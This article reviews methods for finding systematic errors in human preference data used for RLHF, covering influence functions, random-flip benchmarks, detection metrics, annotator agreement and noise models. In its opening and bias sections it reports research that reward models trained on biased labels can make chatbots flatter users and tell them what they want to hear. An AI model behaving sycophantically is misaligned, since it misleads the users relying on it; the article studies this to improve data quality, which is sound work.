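# Finding Systematic Errors in Human Preference Data with Attribution Methods

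## Preference labels, attribution scores and the random-flip test

To create human preference data, a person reads a prompt and two responses, usually from a language model, and marks the response that seems better. AI developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which gives better responses higher scores, and then tune a chatbot by reinforcement learning until its responses score well. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A mistake that annotators make often enough can end up in the reward model and then in the chatbot. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) give flattery as an example in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*. If annotators favour supportive and enthusiastic responses, the reward model may come to rank agreeable responses first, and the chatbot then tells users what they like to hear.

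Rechecking every label costs about as much as collecting the labels again, so it helps to know which ones to check. Attribution methods offer one way to choose them, by giving each training example an attribution score that estimates its effect on the trained model or on some chosen measure of the model. A wrong label should have a bad effect, so it should get a bad score. To test such a method, researchers usually take a dataset with good labels, reverse some of them at random, and count how many of the reversed labels get the worst scores. But annotators' errors are systematic, meaning that their probability depends on the content of the pair, the annotator, or both. For example, annotators favour long or flattering answers and misjudge subjects they know little about.

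### One preference pair and its loss

Suppose, for example, that an annotator compares two responses to the prompt "How long should I boil an egg for a firm yolk?" Response A is one line that gives the time as about ten minutes. Response B compliments the user on a great question, adds a paragraph about protein, and gives the time as five minutes, which leaves the yolk runny. The annotator is skimming and picks B. The prompt, the two responses and the label "B" make up a preference pair, in this case one with the wrong label.

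A reward model computes a score r(x, y) for a response y to a prompt x. To connect scores with choices, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Only the difference between the scores counts. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. If A leads by two points, the probability that an annotator prefers A is 0.88; if A trails by two points, it is 0.12. Training then looks for parameters that make the recorded choices probable, by minimising this loss, summed over all pairs:

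ℓ = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

Suppose the reward model has learned enough about cooking from other pairs to score A two points above B. The egg pair then has a loss of 0.13 with the correct label and 2.13 with the wrong one. The slope of the loss with respect to A's lead over B, which sets the direction and size of a training step, is −0.12 with the correct label and +0.88 with the wrong one. The wrong label therefore moves the parameters in the opposite direction, and about seven times as strongly. Most attribution scores use this difference in some form.

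### What an influence function estimates

The direct way to measure one pair's effect on a model is to delete the pair, retrain and compare the two models. Doing this for each of the 15,000 training pairs that Min and colleagues used would take 15,000 training runs. An influence function estimates each pair's effect using a single trained model. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s and 1980s, mostly for small linear models, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought it to modern machine learning. The estimate takes three steps.

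Begin by reweighting one example. Let θ̂ be the parameters that minimise the average loss over n training examples, and give one example z a little extra weight ε. The new parameters are

θ̂(ε) = the θ that minimises (1/n) Σ ℓ(zᵢ, θ) + ε ℓ(z, θ)

The slope of the total loss is zero at its minimum. At the old minimum θ̂, the average loss is still flat, but the extra term adds a slope of ε∇ℓ(z, θ̂), where ∇ is the gradient, the list of slopes with respect to each parameter. The parameters shift until the curvature of the average loss cancels that slope. For small ε, the shift is −ε H⁻¹∇ℓ(z, θ̂), where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes this curvature. Koh and Liang describe H⁻¹ as measuring the "resistance" of the other training points, since one example can move the model a long way in a direction where the others hardly constrain it.

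Last, translate the shift into a change in something one cares about, say the average loss L_ref on a set of reference pairs. By the chain rule, the rate of change is

I(z) = −∇L_ref(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ̂)

A positive value means that extra weight on z would raise the loss on the reference pairs, so z is harmful, while a negative value means that z helps. Suppose a reward model has one parameter, the credit it gives for length. The preferred answers in the reference pairs are short and correct, so the loss on those pairs rises with the parameter, with a slope of, say, +0.3. In the mislabelled egg pair, the long answer is labelled as preferred, so the pair's loss falls as the parameter rises, with a slope of −0.8. If the curvature is 0.5, the influence is −(0.3)(1/0.5)(−0.8) = +0.48, so the pair is harmful. Reversing the label would reverse the sign of the slope of the pair's loss, and therefore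 the sign of the influence. Deleting an example amounts to setting ε to −1/n, so deleting this pair from a set of 15,000 would lower the reference loss by about 0.00003. The small size of this change doesn't matter for finding errors, which depends only on how the examples rank.

(Conventions differ, annoyingly. Many methods of "data valuation" give high scores to good examples, so that the suspects sit at the bottom of the list instead of the top.)

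The derivation assumes a smooth loss with a single minimum, and a training run that has reached it. Neural networks generally don't meet these assumptions. Koh and Liang tested how much this matters on a convolutional network with only 2,616 parameters that had not converged. They removed each of the 100 most influential examples in turn, resumed training, and found a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual changes in loss. For larger models the obstacle is the size of H, which has as many rows and columns as the model has parameters, so researchers have developed many approximations. *DataInf* (Kwon, Wu and colleagues, 2023) replaces the inverse of an average of matrices with the average of their inverses, which are easier to compute. Min and colleagues build on that method for reward models and also compress each gradient from 42 million numbers to about 65,000.

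Attribution scores also depend on the choice of reference pairs. If no trusted pairs exist, the example being scored can serve as its own reference, and the resulting score is called self-influence.

Three other scores come up often. TracIn adds up, over checkpoints saved during training, how much a training step on the example would have changed the target loss. Data Shapley averages the change in accuracy from adding the example to training subsets of every size. Data-OOB (for "out-of-bag") trains many models on random resamples of the data and compares an example's label with the predictions of the models that weren't trained on that example.

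### The random-flip test

The random-flip test starts with a dataset whose labels are good enough to treat as correct. The researcher reverses a known share of the labels, choosing examples at random with equal probability. These artificial errors are called uniform flips. The researcher then trains a model on the damaged data, scores every example, and counts the flips going down the ranking from the most suspicious label. The test is popular largely because the researcher knows exactly which labels are wrong without having to check them.

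Koh and Liang (2017) ran the random-flip test on spam classification. They took 4,147 training emails from the Enron1 dataset, flipped a random 10% of the labels, and trained a logistic regression on word counts. Then they simulated a person checking the emails in a given order and correcting each flipped label. Over 40 repetitions with different flips each time, ranking by self-influence uncovered the flips faster than ranking by training loss, and much faster than checking in random order. None of the rankings used the test data. The experiment was one of several demonstrations in a paper mainly about explaining predictions, but later work kept using its design.

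### AUC, precision and rare errors

A ranking can score well on one measure and poorly on another. Precision is the share of flagged labels that are wrong. Recall is the share of all wrong labels that are flagged. The F1 score combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR/(P + R). All three require a cut-off between flagged and unflagged labels. Precision among the top k sets the cut-off at k, which might be the number of labels someone has time to recheck.

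Average precision avoids the cut-off by taking the precision at the rank of each wrong label and averaging these values. It is close to the area under the precision-recall curve, and a random ordering scores roughly the error rate. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen wrong label above a randomly chosen correct one. A random ordering scores 0.5 on average, whatever the error rate.

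That makes AUC useful for comparing datasets but misleading for planning a recheck. Each row below describes 10,000 preference pairs and a detector with an AUC of 0.80, whose scores for wrong and correct labels follow two bell curves of equal width. Only the number of errors changes between rows.

| Wrong labels in 10,000 | Labels to flag to catch half of them | Share of those flags that are right | Wrong labels among the top 100 |
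|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (20%) | about 1,940 | 52% | about 85 |
| 500 (5%) | about 1,360 | 18% | about 45 |
| 100 (1%) | about 1,210 | 4% | about 12 |

When errors are rare, even a small fraction of the correct labels can outnumber them. In the last row, a reviewer would read about 1,200 pairs to correct 50. The middle row is realistic for at least some preference experiments. When Min and colleagues planted biased labels in a dataset, they changed 6.56% of the labels in one experiment and 4.17% in the other.

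The measures can also diverge in the opposite direction, with high precision at the top of the ranking and an AUC at chance. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, trained an image classifier on 45,000 pictures from the CIFAR-10 dataset, a fifth of them with random wrong labels, and measured influence on 5,000 pictures with trusted labels. TracIn, with the loss on the trusted pictures as its target, had an AUC of 0.501, yet 81% of the top 1% of its ranking had wrong labels. Replacing that loss with the raw score the model gives the correct class raised the AUC to 0.716 and the precision in the top 10% from 54% to 83%. For another method, the influence approximation LiSSA, the same replacement lowered both numbers. A single figure for "TracIn" or "influence functions" therefore means little without the target and the measure, and papers often mention one of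 the two only in the details.

### Results on random flips

Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2023) turned the test into a standard benchmark in *OpenDataVal*. They compared eleven methods on samples of 1,000 training examples, flipping 5, 10, 15 or 20% of the labels, usually with logistic regression as the model, and repeated the experiments 50 times. Instead of choosing a cut-off, they used a clustering algorithm (k-means) to divide the scores into two groups and treated the group with the lower average as the wrong labels. Data-OOB was clearly the best method on most of the six tabular datasets in the main comparison. On MiniBooNE, one of these datasets, with 20% of the labels flipped, it reached an F1 of 0.65, against 0.53 for the runner-up, a Shapley method for nearest-neighbour classifiers. Random scores got 0.29, the same as a coin toss, which would catch half of the errors with a precision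 of 20%. Data Shapley did reasonably well, but the influence function was among the methods that did no better than random.

The benchmark's influence function is a variant that trains many models on random subsets of the data, as Wibiral, Belaid and colleagues (2024) point out in *LossVal*, so that last result doesn't test the gradient formula. The same code also did well in another study. *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (2026) takes its influence function from OpenDataVal, flips 5% of the labels and flags the 5% with the lowest values. There, the influence function and a soft-label version of Shapley values were the two best methods overall. The two studies use different models and datasets, but the cut-off probably also explains part of the difference in results, since clustering can put the boundary in the wrong place even when the ranking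 is decent.

On a fraud dataset, the top method reached an F1 of 0.52. Because the test flags as many labels as were flipped, F1 equals precision, so about half of the method's flags were right. On a dataset of advertising clicks, no method got above 0.09. F1 doesn't measure whether correcting the flagged labels improves the model. In the paper, soft-label Shapley values found more of the planted errors, but correcting the first few often left the model's accuracy unchanged. Hard-label values, which count an example only when it changes a prediction, found fewer planted errors but more labels whose reversal improved the model, including some that nobody had flipped.

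Schoch, Xu and Ji (2022), in *CS-SHAPLEY*, shuffled the labels of a random 20% of the training data instead of flipping them, so an example can get its old label back. They then inspected examples from the lowest value upward and reported the area under the precision-recall curve. Their method, a Shapley value based mainly on an example's contribution to accuracy on its own class, had the highest area on seven of nine datasets with logistic regression. The variation across datasets was at least as striking as the variation across Shapley methods, with the winning method's area ranging from 0.44 on a diabetes dataset to 0.88 on handwritten digits. Leave-one-out, which retrains the model once without each example, never exceeded 0.37.

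The test became a routine check for language models. Kwon and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels in four two-class text datasets from the GLUE collection and fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a language model with several hundred million parameters. DataInf had a higher AUC than the other two fast approximations on all four datasets. It also did about as well as the exact influence function, and sometimes better, although it took 13 seconds on one dataset where the exact computation took over three hours. Kwon and colleagues suggest that the exact function can do worse because correct labels can also have a large influence, especially on ambiguous examples near the boundary between classes. A good AUC for finding flipped labels is therefore weak evidence that a method estimates influence accurately. *HyperINF* (2024), a later approximation, was also tested on detecting mislabelled data in GLUE,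 and Wibiral and colleagues reused OpenDataVal's noisy-label task.

By 2026 the protocols had become somewhat more varied. Li, Zhao and colleagues still used uniform noise, at rates from 5 to 40%. Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*, flipped labels in one direction only, though they still chose at random which labels within the class to flip. They kept the fours and nines from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, relabelled 20% of the nines as fours, and averaged each training image's influence over the test images that the model got wrong. One threshold flagged almost 90% of the flips and only 0.4% of the other images. Their counts imply that about 96% of the flagged images were flips, a rare result that is good enough for a reviewer with limited time. On chest X-rays, where they changed 20% of the positive labels for fluid around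 the lungs to negative, the flipped labels also tended to score higher, but the separation was weaker.

Two other studies used errors less like uniform flips. Min and colleagues reversed preference labels to favour long or flattering responses. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, tested their detector on uniform noise at 20% and 60% and on mistakes made by human annotators. Their method normalises each example's gradient, removing its size but keeping its pattern, because a network that trains long enough fits even its wrong labels. The loss and gradient then both shrink, and the sevenfold contrast in the egg example disappears. Across 22 image settings, the detector had a mean AUC of 0.949, compared with 0.935 for TracIn, which had access to checkpoints from earlier in training.

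### What a uniform flip leaves out

Flipping labels uniformly at random makes errors unrelated to the examples' content and equally common across annotators. No group of annotators can guarantee either property. At a flip rate of 10 or 20%, each wrong label sits among similar examples whose labels are mostly right. Disagreement with similar examples is the strongest sign of a wrong label, according to *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification*, so the test itself creates the evidence that detectors rely on.

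The egg pair may offer no such evidence. If annotators picked the long, flattering response in most similar pairs, the reward model would have learned to score B higher, and the wrong label would look ordinary. The kind of error matters even when the errors are artificial. In a dataset with 1,000 classes, the detector of Li, Fan and colleagues recovered 97% of the labels that had been changed to a random species, but only 49% of those changed to a related one. A detector that finds random flips may therefore still miss labels that people got systematically wrong.

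## What goes wrong in human preference labels

Many preference datasets have only one label per pair and no record of which labels are wrong. Researchers usually report agreement instead of an error rate. They show some of the pairs to two or more people and count how often their choices match. Two people choosing at random would match half the time.

### How often annotators agree

For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI hired and trained contractors, called labelers, to compare summaries of Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes a similar effort for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Anthropic gave its crowdworkers more freedom, largely letting them decide what "helpful" means, when it collected HH-RLHF, the dataset of chatbot conversations behind *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement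 Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). *HREF* (2024), a benchmark for following instructions, and *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, also include human comparisons.

| Task | Whose choices | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | a labeler and a researcher | 77% (± 2) |
| Reddit summaries | two researchers | 73% (± 4) |
| InstructGPT | two labelers who produced training data | 72.6% (± 1.5) |
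| InstructGPT | two labelers from a separate group | 77.3% (± 1.3) |
| HH-RLHF | a crowdworker and a researcher | about 63%, on about 320 pairs |
| *HREF* | one annotator and the rest, four per pair | 67.0% |
| *RMB* | student annotators, on helpfulness | 70% |
| *RMB* | student annotators, on harmlessness | 86% |

In the InstructGPT study, a separate group of labelers did not take the screening test that the training labelers had passed, yet they agreed with each other more often than the training labelers did. This suggests that higher agreement does not necessarily mean better labels.

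These figures don't determine error rates, because people can disagree without anyone being wrong. OpenAI's labelers agreed with each other on 72% of the summary pairs in the training data. If every pair has one right answer, and each person finds it with probability a, independently of everyone else, then two people agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². Agreement of 72% gives a = 0.83, or 17% wrong labels. But agreement would also be 72% if nobody made mistakes, everyone gave the same answer on 44% of the pairs, and the other 56% were toss-ups.

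In the summary project, taking the majority vote of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77% on pairs with enough labels, which helps to choose between these explanations. Agreement would have risen to 78% if labelers and researchers made independent mistakes at the same rate, and not at all if every disagreement were a toss-up. So many of the disputed pairs do have a more popular side. That side may still be wrong, because a mistake that most people make also raises agreement. The same figures would also appear if nobody were mistaken and 17% of people sincerely preferred the other summary.

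### Biases that agreement doesn't reveal

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo found in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) that confident writing causes this kind of shared mistake. They had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers, with hidden instructions to sound authoritative or unsure. Crowdworkers then marked the errors in 1,500 responses. The researchers checked about 300 of these themselves to estimate the true error rates.

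| Hidden instruction | Responses with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound unsure | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers reported the fewest errors where the researchers found the most. The researchers checked only about 60 responses in each style, so their figures are rough, but the gap in the last row is too wide to be a sampling accident. Carelessness doesn't explain the gap well either. In an earlier experiment with the same kind of workers, Hosking and colleagues included responses to a different prompt, and the workers rated them below the alternative over 97% of the time. The workers were reading the responses, but they probably weren't looking up facts, although the instructions told them to.

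Those workers were marking errors, which is a different task from choosing between responses. Other workers scored overall quality, and their scores correlated with assertiveness at 0.68. The researchers couldn't tell whether assertive responses seemed better or better responses seemed more assertive. Factual errors lowered the quality scores much less than refusals did. Scores also rose with length until responses became repetitive.

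Human preference labels can favor flattery. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) uses a logistic regression to predict which response annotators chose in the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, based on a list of features of the responses. The regression was right 71.3% of the time on new pairs, about as often as a preference model with 52 billion parameters. Other things being equal, annotators were somewhat more likely to choose a response that matched the user's beliefs. They were also more likely to choose a truthful one, so flattery is one influence among several.

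Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They used a language model to grade how far each response agrees with the user, and its grades matched human judgements on 92% of 299 items. In 18,060 HH-RLHF comparisons, the chosen response agreed with the user more than the rejected one in 35.5% of cases and less in 24.9%, a margin of 10.6 points. The margin was 8.6 points in 12,759 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public votes on chatbots' answers. It was only 1.5 points in 32,891 comparisons from Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries.

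However, agreeing with the user is often right. When the user made a valid factual claim, the margin in favor of the more agreeable response was over 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. Labels that favor agreement are more suspect when the user was wrong. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable response. A detector that treated every win for the more agreeable response as suspect would therefore flag many correct labels.

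These studies tested for biases that researchers already suspected. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) used an algorithm to find them instead. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that learned to describe the difference between two responses using about four of 32 features. A language model described each feature in words, and a regression estimated how much the feature changed a response's chance of winning, with length held constant. The researchers applied this method to seven datasets after removing questions with an objectively correct answer. In Chatbot Arena, headings, lists and bold type raised the chance of winning by 19 percentage points, and refusing the request lowered it by 31. In HH-RLHF, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered it by 14.

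The effects are correlations, and some are misleading. Responses in Community Alignment did 34 points worse when they mentioned sustainability, although three quarters of the dataset's annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues read the examples and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to those prompts. The effects can also change direction between datasets, so no single adjustment can correct human bias in all of them. Flippant jokes, for example, helped responses on Reddit and in Chatbot Arena but hurt them in HH-RLHF.

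The way a page presents the responses may also matter. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, lists prefix bias, in which the opening of a response has too much weight, and notes that researchers have hardly studied how the interface affects people's choices. Developers can at least randomise the order of the two responses, so that a habit of picking the left-hand one favours no particular kind of content. The resulting errors would then look much like uniform flips, though concentrated on close pairs.

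### Four things that look like a wrong label

The annotator in the earlier example preferred a long, flattering answer with the wrong boiling time to a short, correct one. They may have meant to click on the other answer, which would be a slip. Or the compliment and the extra detail may have swayed them. If they would change their mind on learning that five minutes leaves the yolk runny, their preference reflects a bias they would disown on reflection.

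Now suppose both answers give the right time. If they differ only in wording, the pair is a near-tie, and either label is acceptable. If one is a single line and the other adds a useful paragraph about protein, some people will prefer the shorter answer and others the longer one, and both groups will stand by their choice. Their disagreement comes from a real difference in values or taste.

A dataset with one label per pair can't separate these cases, but further questions can.

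| What happened | The same annotator, asked again | Other annotators | The annotator, after hearing the facts and others' reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | usually picks the other response | mostly pick the other response | corrects the label |
| Bias disowned on reflection | repeats the choice | often make the same choice | changes the label |
| Near-tie | may pick either | split | may still pick either |
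| Difference in values | repeats the choice | split, and stay split | keeps the label |

Near-ties are common enough to affect agreement rates. In the summary project, two researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, asked GPT-4 to relabel 512 HH-RLHF pairs twelve times each. They sorted the pairs by the gap between the two responses' reward model scores. GPT-4 gave the same answer all twelve times on fewer than 40% of the pairs in the fifth with the smallest gaps. In the fifth with the largest gaps, it did so on more than half, and its choices matched the original human label 83% of the time. People may be inconsistent on different pairs than GPT-4 is.

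Differences in taste seem to be even more common. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual annotations behind two datasets previously released with only combined labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. The researchers called a pair diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one preference was more than slight. By this definition, 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. Annotators had strong preferences on both sides in 11% of the MultiPref pairs and 15% of the HelpSteer2 pairs.

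To find out why, the researchers read samples of the diverging pairs and assigned causes, often more than one per pair.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| One refusal against another | 20% | 0% |
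| Factual or other errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences, not annotators' mistakes. The table only partly supports this. It shows what the researchers thought the annotators disagreed about, but an annotator who chose the longer response may have wanted the detail or may have been impressed by the length. The researchers also agreed only moderately on the causes when they classified the same pairs independently (Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was just under 0.6). Still, annotators can disagree without making a mistake when a prompt has two valid readings.

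A reward model doesn't easily detect this kind of disagreement. Zhang and colleagues trained ordinary Bradley-Terry reward models and tested whether a small score gap indicated a diverging pair. The AUC was 0.46 on MultiPref and 0.48 on HelpSteer2, slightly worse than chance. Small gaps did go with unstable labels in the GPT-4 experiment, but there Lin and colleagues asked one judge many times, which picks out near-ties. Zhang and colleagues compared different people, who can each be quite sure of opposite answers. On a divisive pair, the reward model often scores one group's preferred response much higher. The other group's labels then have a high loss and a large gradient, just like the wrong label in the egg example, so using attribution scores to find errors can flag a minority's taste as a mistake.

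(Reward models can learn to do better. When Zhang and colleagues trained one to predict the whole spread of annotators' ratings on HelpSteer2, the AUC rose to 0.65.)

### Asking annotators to review their reasons

The most direct way to separate errors from real differences in judgment is to go back to the annotators. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) did this for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. This isn't a preference task, but its labels also mix mistakes with defensible disagreement.

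Four annotators labelled 500 items and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label, producing 1,933 explanations. At least a month later, they reviewed all the explanations for each item, including their own, without names attached, and judged whether each one made sense. A label counts as an error if everyone who gave it now rejects their own explanation for it. Merging identical labels on the same item left 878 labels, of which 129 (15%) were errors. Much variation remained after the errors were removed, with an average of 1.5 acceptable labels per item.

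The researchers then tested how well various methods could rank these errors above the other labels. The figures below are average precision.

| Ranking method | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Random order | 14.7% |
| Average probability that a small language model gave the label during training | 22.8% |
| GPT-4, after reading the explanations | 31.3% |
| Number of votes from 100 crowdworkers | 32.5% |
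| Number of votes from the four annotators | 40.8% |
| Acceptance of the explanations by the other three annotators | 46.5% |
| Votes from the four annotators, with ties broken by the training probabilities | 50.4% |

The method in the second row is the closest to an attribution method, because it uses only the labels and a model trained on them. It was barely better than a random order, and about three quarters of the 100 labels it ranked highest weren't errors. Some of these false alarms were valid minority labels. Others were on items with only one acceptable label, so real disagreement can't explain them. Still, using this weak signal to break ties between human votes worked better than every other method.

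The test was deliberately hard. All the items came from a collection that earlier annotators had disagreed about, and Weber-Genzel and colleagues avoided artificial errors because earlier work had found them easy to spot. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and was given explanations that the training-based methods lacked, so its results are weak evidence of what a current language model could do with labels alone.

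*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses VariErr as its case study because the repeated judgements from its two rounds make it possible to estimate an item's difficulty separately from stable differences between annotators. The protocol can't expose a bias that annotators still hold in the second round, a month later. Someone who trusts confident prose in the first round will probably still trust it in the second and approve their own label.

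### Whose judgement counts as correct

In one VariErr item, annotators read that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each and judged whether it follows that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator answered that the text contradicts the $5 claim but later rejected that answer, while two of the other three annotators accepted it. Whether the label counts as an error therefore depends on whether we use the first annotator's judgement or that of the majority of the others.

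Across the dataset, the number of errors depends heavily on who judges the labels. It rises from 129 (15% of labels) to 236 (27%) if peers decide. When a detector flags a label that only peers reject, the flag is a hit under the peer standard but a false alarm under the other, so the detector's accuracy can't be measured until someone decides whose judgement counts.

Preference data can raise the same problem with higher stakes. Many of the refusals that Chatbot Arena users voted against were refusals of toxic requests, and the users may well have meant those votes. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on 1,000 of the pairs where this pattern was strongest, then trained a reward model on the modified dataset. Its accuracy on a set of safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would get 25%, and its other abilities didn't suffer. The reversals corrected up to 1,000 errors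 if the labels are supposed to follow a safety policy, but introduced up to that many if they are supposed to record what users wanted.

One response to disagreement is to write down what counts as a good answer. OpenAI did this for summaries, listing criteria in rough order of importance, from capturing the essence of the post to matching its style. New labelers practised on shared examples, and OpenAI kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. On this view, a label that breaks the guideline is wrong, even if the labeler was sincere. Discussion seems to increase agreement, since the researchers agreed on about 95% of the comparisons they had talked over but only 73% without discussion, although they had written the guideline themselves. They also wrote in it that no firm rule could settle how to trade one criterion against another.

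On the opposing view, disagreement is information about people or about the question. If a quarter of users want short answers, a dataset in which every label favours long ones is misleading, even if each label matches the majority. Zhang and colleagues make a similar argument for training reward models on all annotators' labels. The summary project also offers some support, since dropping the labelers who agreed least with others didn't improve the reward model, and dropping low-confidence labels made it worse. But some preferences are hard to defend as a matter of perspective. Anthropic told its crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, and they still often preferred responses with links that didn't work.

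In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues that the right standard for judging labels depends on the annotators' role. If annotators are extending the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, the designers' own labels are the right test, and designers can overrule annotators freely. Annotators may instead be providing evidence. When that evidence is about facts, expertise matters and agreement is a good sign, but when it is about what a population thinks, disagreement is part of the result. Annotators may also have authority to decide as representatives of the public, in which case a designer who changes their labels is overriding a decision that was theirs to make. Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate questions and choosing a role for each.

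Anyone looking for wrong labels therefore has to decide who should supply the trusted reference set before running a detector. In the egg example, they can check the boiling time by asking a cook or using a kitchen timer. The developer decides whether a chatbot should compliment its users, if the annotators' job is to apply the developer's policy. How long the answer should be depends on its readers, and an annotator's label about length can hardly be wrong unless they clicked on the wrong response.

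## Errors that depend on the pair being judged

Once a developer has decided whose judgement counts, a label is wrong if it disagrees with that judgement. The literature on label noise describes such errors with a flip rate, the probability that the recorded label is the reverse of the true one. Most of this literature is about classifying images or text, but it also applies to preference pairs, where the two classes are "A is better" and "B is better".

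Let η(x) be the probability that the true label of a pair x is A. It can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, because people who apply the standard faithfully can still disagree on a close pair. Let q(x) be the probability that the recorded label is A. It depends on η(x) and on two flip rates, where f_A(x) is the probability that a true A is recorded as B, and f_B(x) is the probability that a true B is recorded as A.

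### From one flip rate to a rate for every pair

Noise models differ in what the flip rates can depend on. The hierarchy below is much the same as the one in Im and Grigas (2023), *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, but the examples here come from preference data.

| Noise model | Flip rates | An error it can describe |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | one number for all pairs and both labels | a misclick |
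| Label-dependent | two numbers, one for each true label | a habit of picking the left-hand response |
| Instance-dependent, equal rates | f_A(x) = f_B(x), varying with the pair | guessing when both responses are long |
| Instance- and label-dependent | f_A(x) and f_B(x), each varying with the pair | a lean towards the longer response |

The constant model is the uniform flip. The label-dependent model matters in ordinary classification, where annotators may miss a disease more often than they diagnose it wrongly. It adds little for preference pairs, because "A" is only a position on the screen and shuffling the responses evens out the error rates for "A" and "B".

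Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, analyse the most general model. Nature draws the true label with probability η(x), and the annotation process then flips it or leaves it alone. A recorded A is therefore either a true A that survived or a true B that flipped:

q(x) = (1 − f_A(x)) η(x) + f_B(x) (1 − η(x))

Menon and colleagues also require f_A(x) + f_B(x) to be below 1 for every pair. As η rises from 0 to 1, q moves from f_B to 1 − f_A, a change of 1 − f_A − f_B. If the two rates sum to 1, q is the same whatever the truth, so the label carries no information. If they sum to more than 1, a label for A is evidence for B. The condition is weak enough to allow 90% of the true labels for A to flip, as long as fewer than 10% of the true labels for B do.

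### Errors on close pairs

When the two rates are equal, the condition puts both below one half, and the formula simplifies to

q − ½ = (1 − 2f)(η − ½)

If the flip rate is below 50% for every pair, flips pull the recorded labels towards an even split but never past it, so the response that deserves most of the labels still gets most of them. Menon and colleagues prove that, given enough data and a flexible enough model, a method that finds the best classifier for the noisy labels also finds the best one for the true labels. If the classifier falls short of the best on the noisy labels, its shortfall on the true labels can be up to 1/(1 − 2f) times as large, where f is the highest flip rate, or five times as large if f is 40%.

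The order of the pairs is less reliable, because error rates can differ between pairs. If η is 0.9 for one pair and 40% of its labels flip, 58% of its recorded labels favour A. A pair with η of 0.7 and no errors gets 70%, so it looks like the clearer win for A.

Menon and colleagues assume that flip rates are highest where η is close to one half, the boundary where both labels are equally likely, and fall as the better response becomes more obvious. If the two flip rates differ, the gap between them must also meet a condition. They call this boundary-consistent noise. It's a reasonable first guess about people, who make more mistakes on harder questions. Under this assumption q puts the pairs in the same order as η, so maximising AUC on the noisy labels also maximises it on the true ones. AUC here measures how well a model ranks examples by class, not how well a detector finds errors.

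Menon and colleagues tried this on handwritten sixes and sevens, flipping labels most often near the boundary. With 30% of the training labels flipped, a plain linear model classified 94% of the clean test digits correctly. With 45% flipped, its accuracy fell to 69%, while Isotron, an algorithm that also learns how quickly the probabilities change across the boundary, reached 81%.

Labels on near-ties also vary when there are no errors. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response that trails by half a point should win 38% of the time, and one that trails by four points only 2%. Errors on an exact tie are undetectable, since flipping 40% of the labels at η = ½ leaves q at ½.

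Papers on noisy preferences treat the variation on near-ties differently. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, assume that one response in each pair is certainly better, so they would count the 38% as noise. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, draw a label from the Bradley-Terry model and treat flipping as a later step, which separates the variation on near-ties from noise.

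Noise near the boundary does much more damage once flip rates there exceed one half. *Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning* (2020) describes a test in which a network picks out the pictures of clothing that most resemble another class, and the researchers relabel all of them as that class. They changed 35% of the labels in both the training and validation sets and compared the result with uniform noise at the same rate.

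| Noise | Accuracy on noisy validation labels | Accuracy on clean test labels |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 58% | 89% |
| Near the boundary | 83% | 76% |

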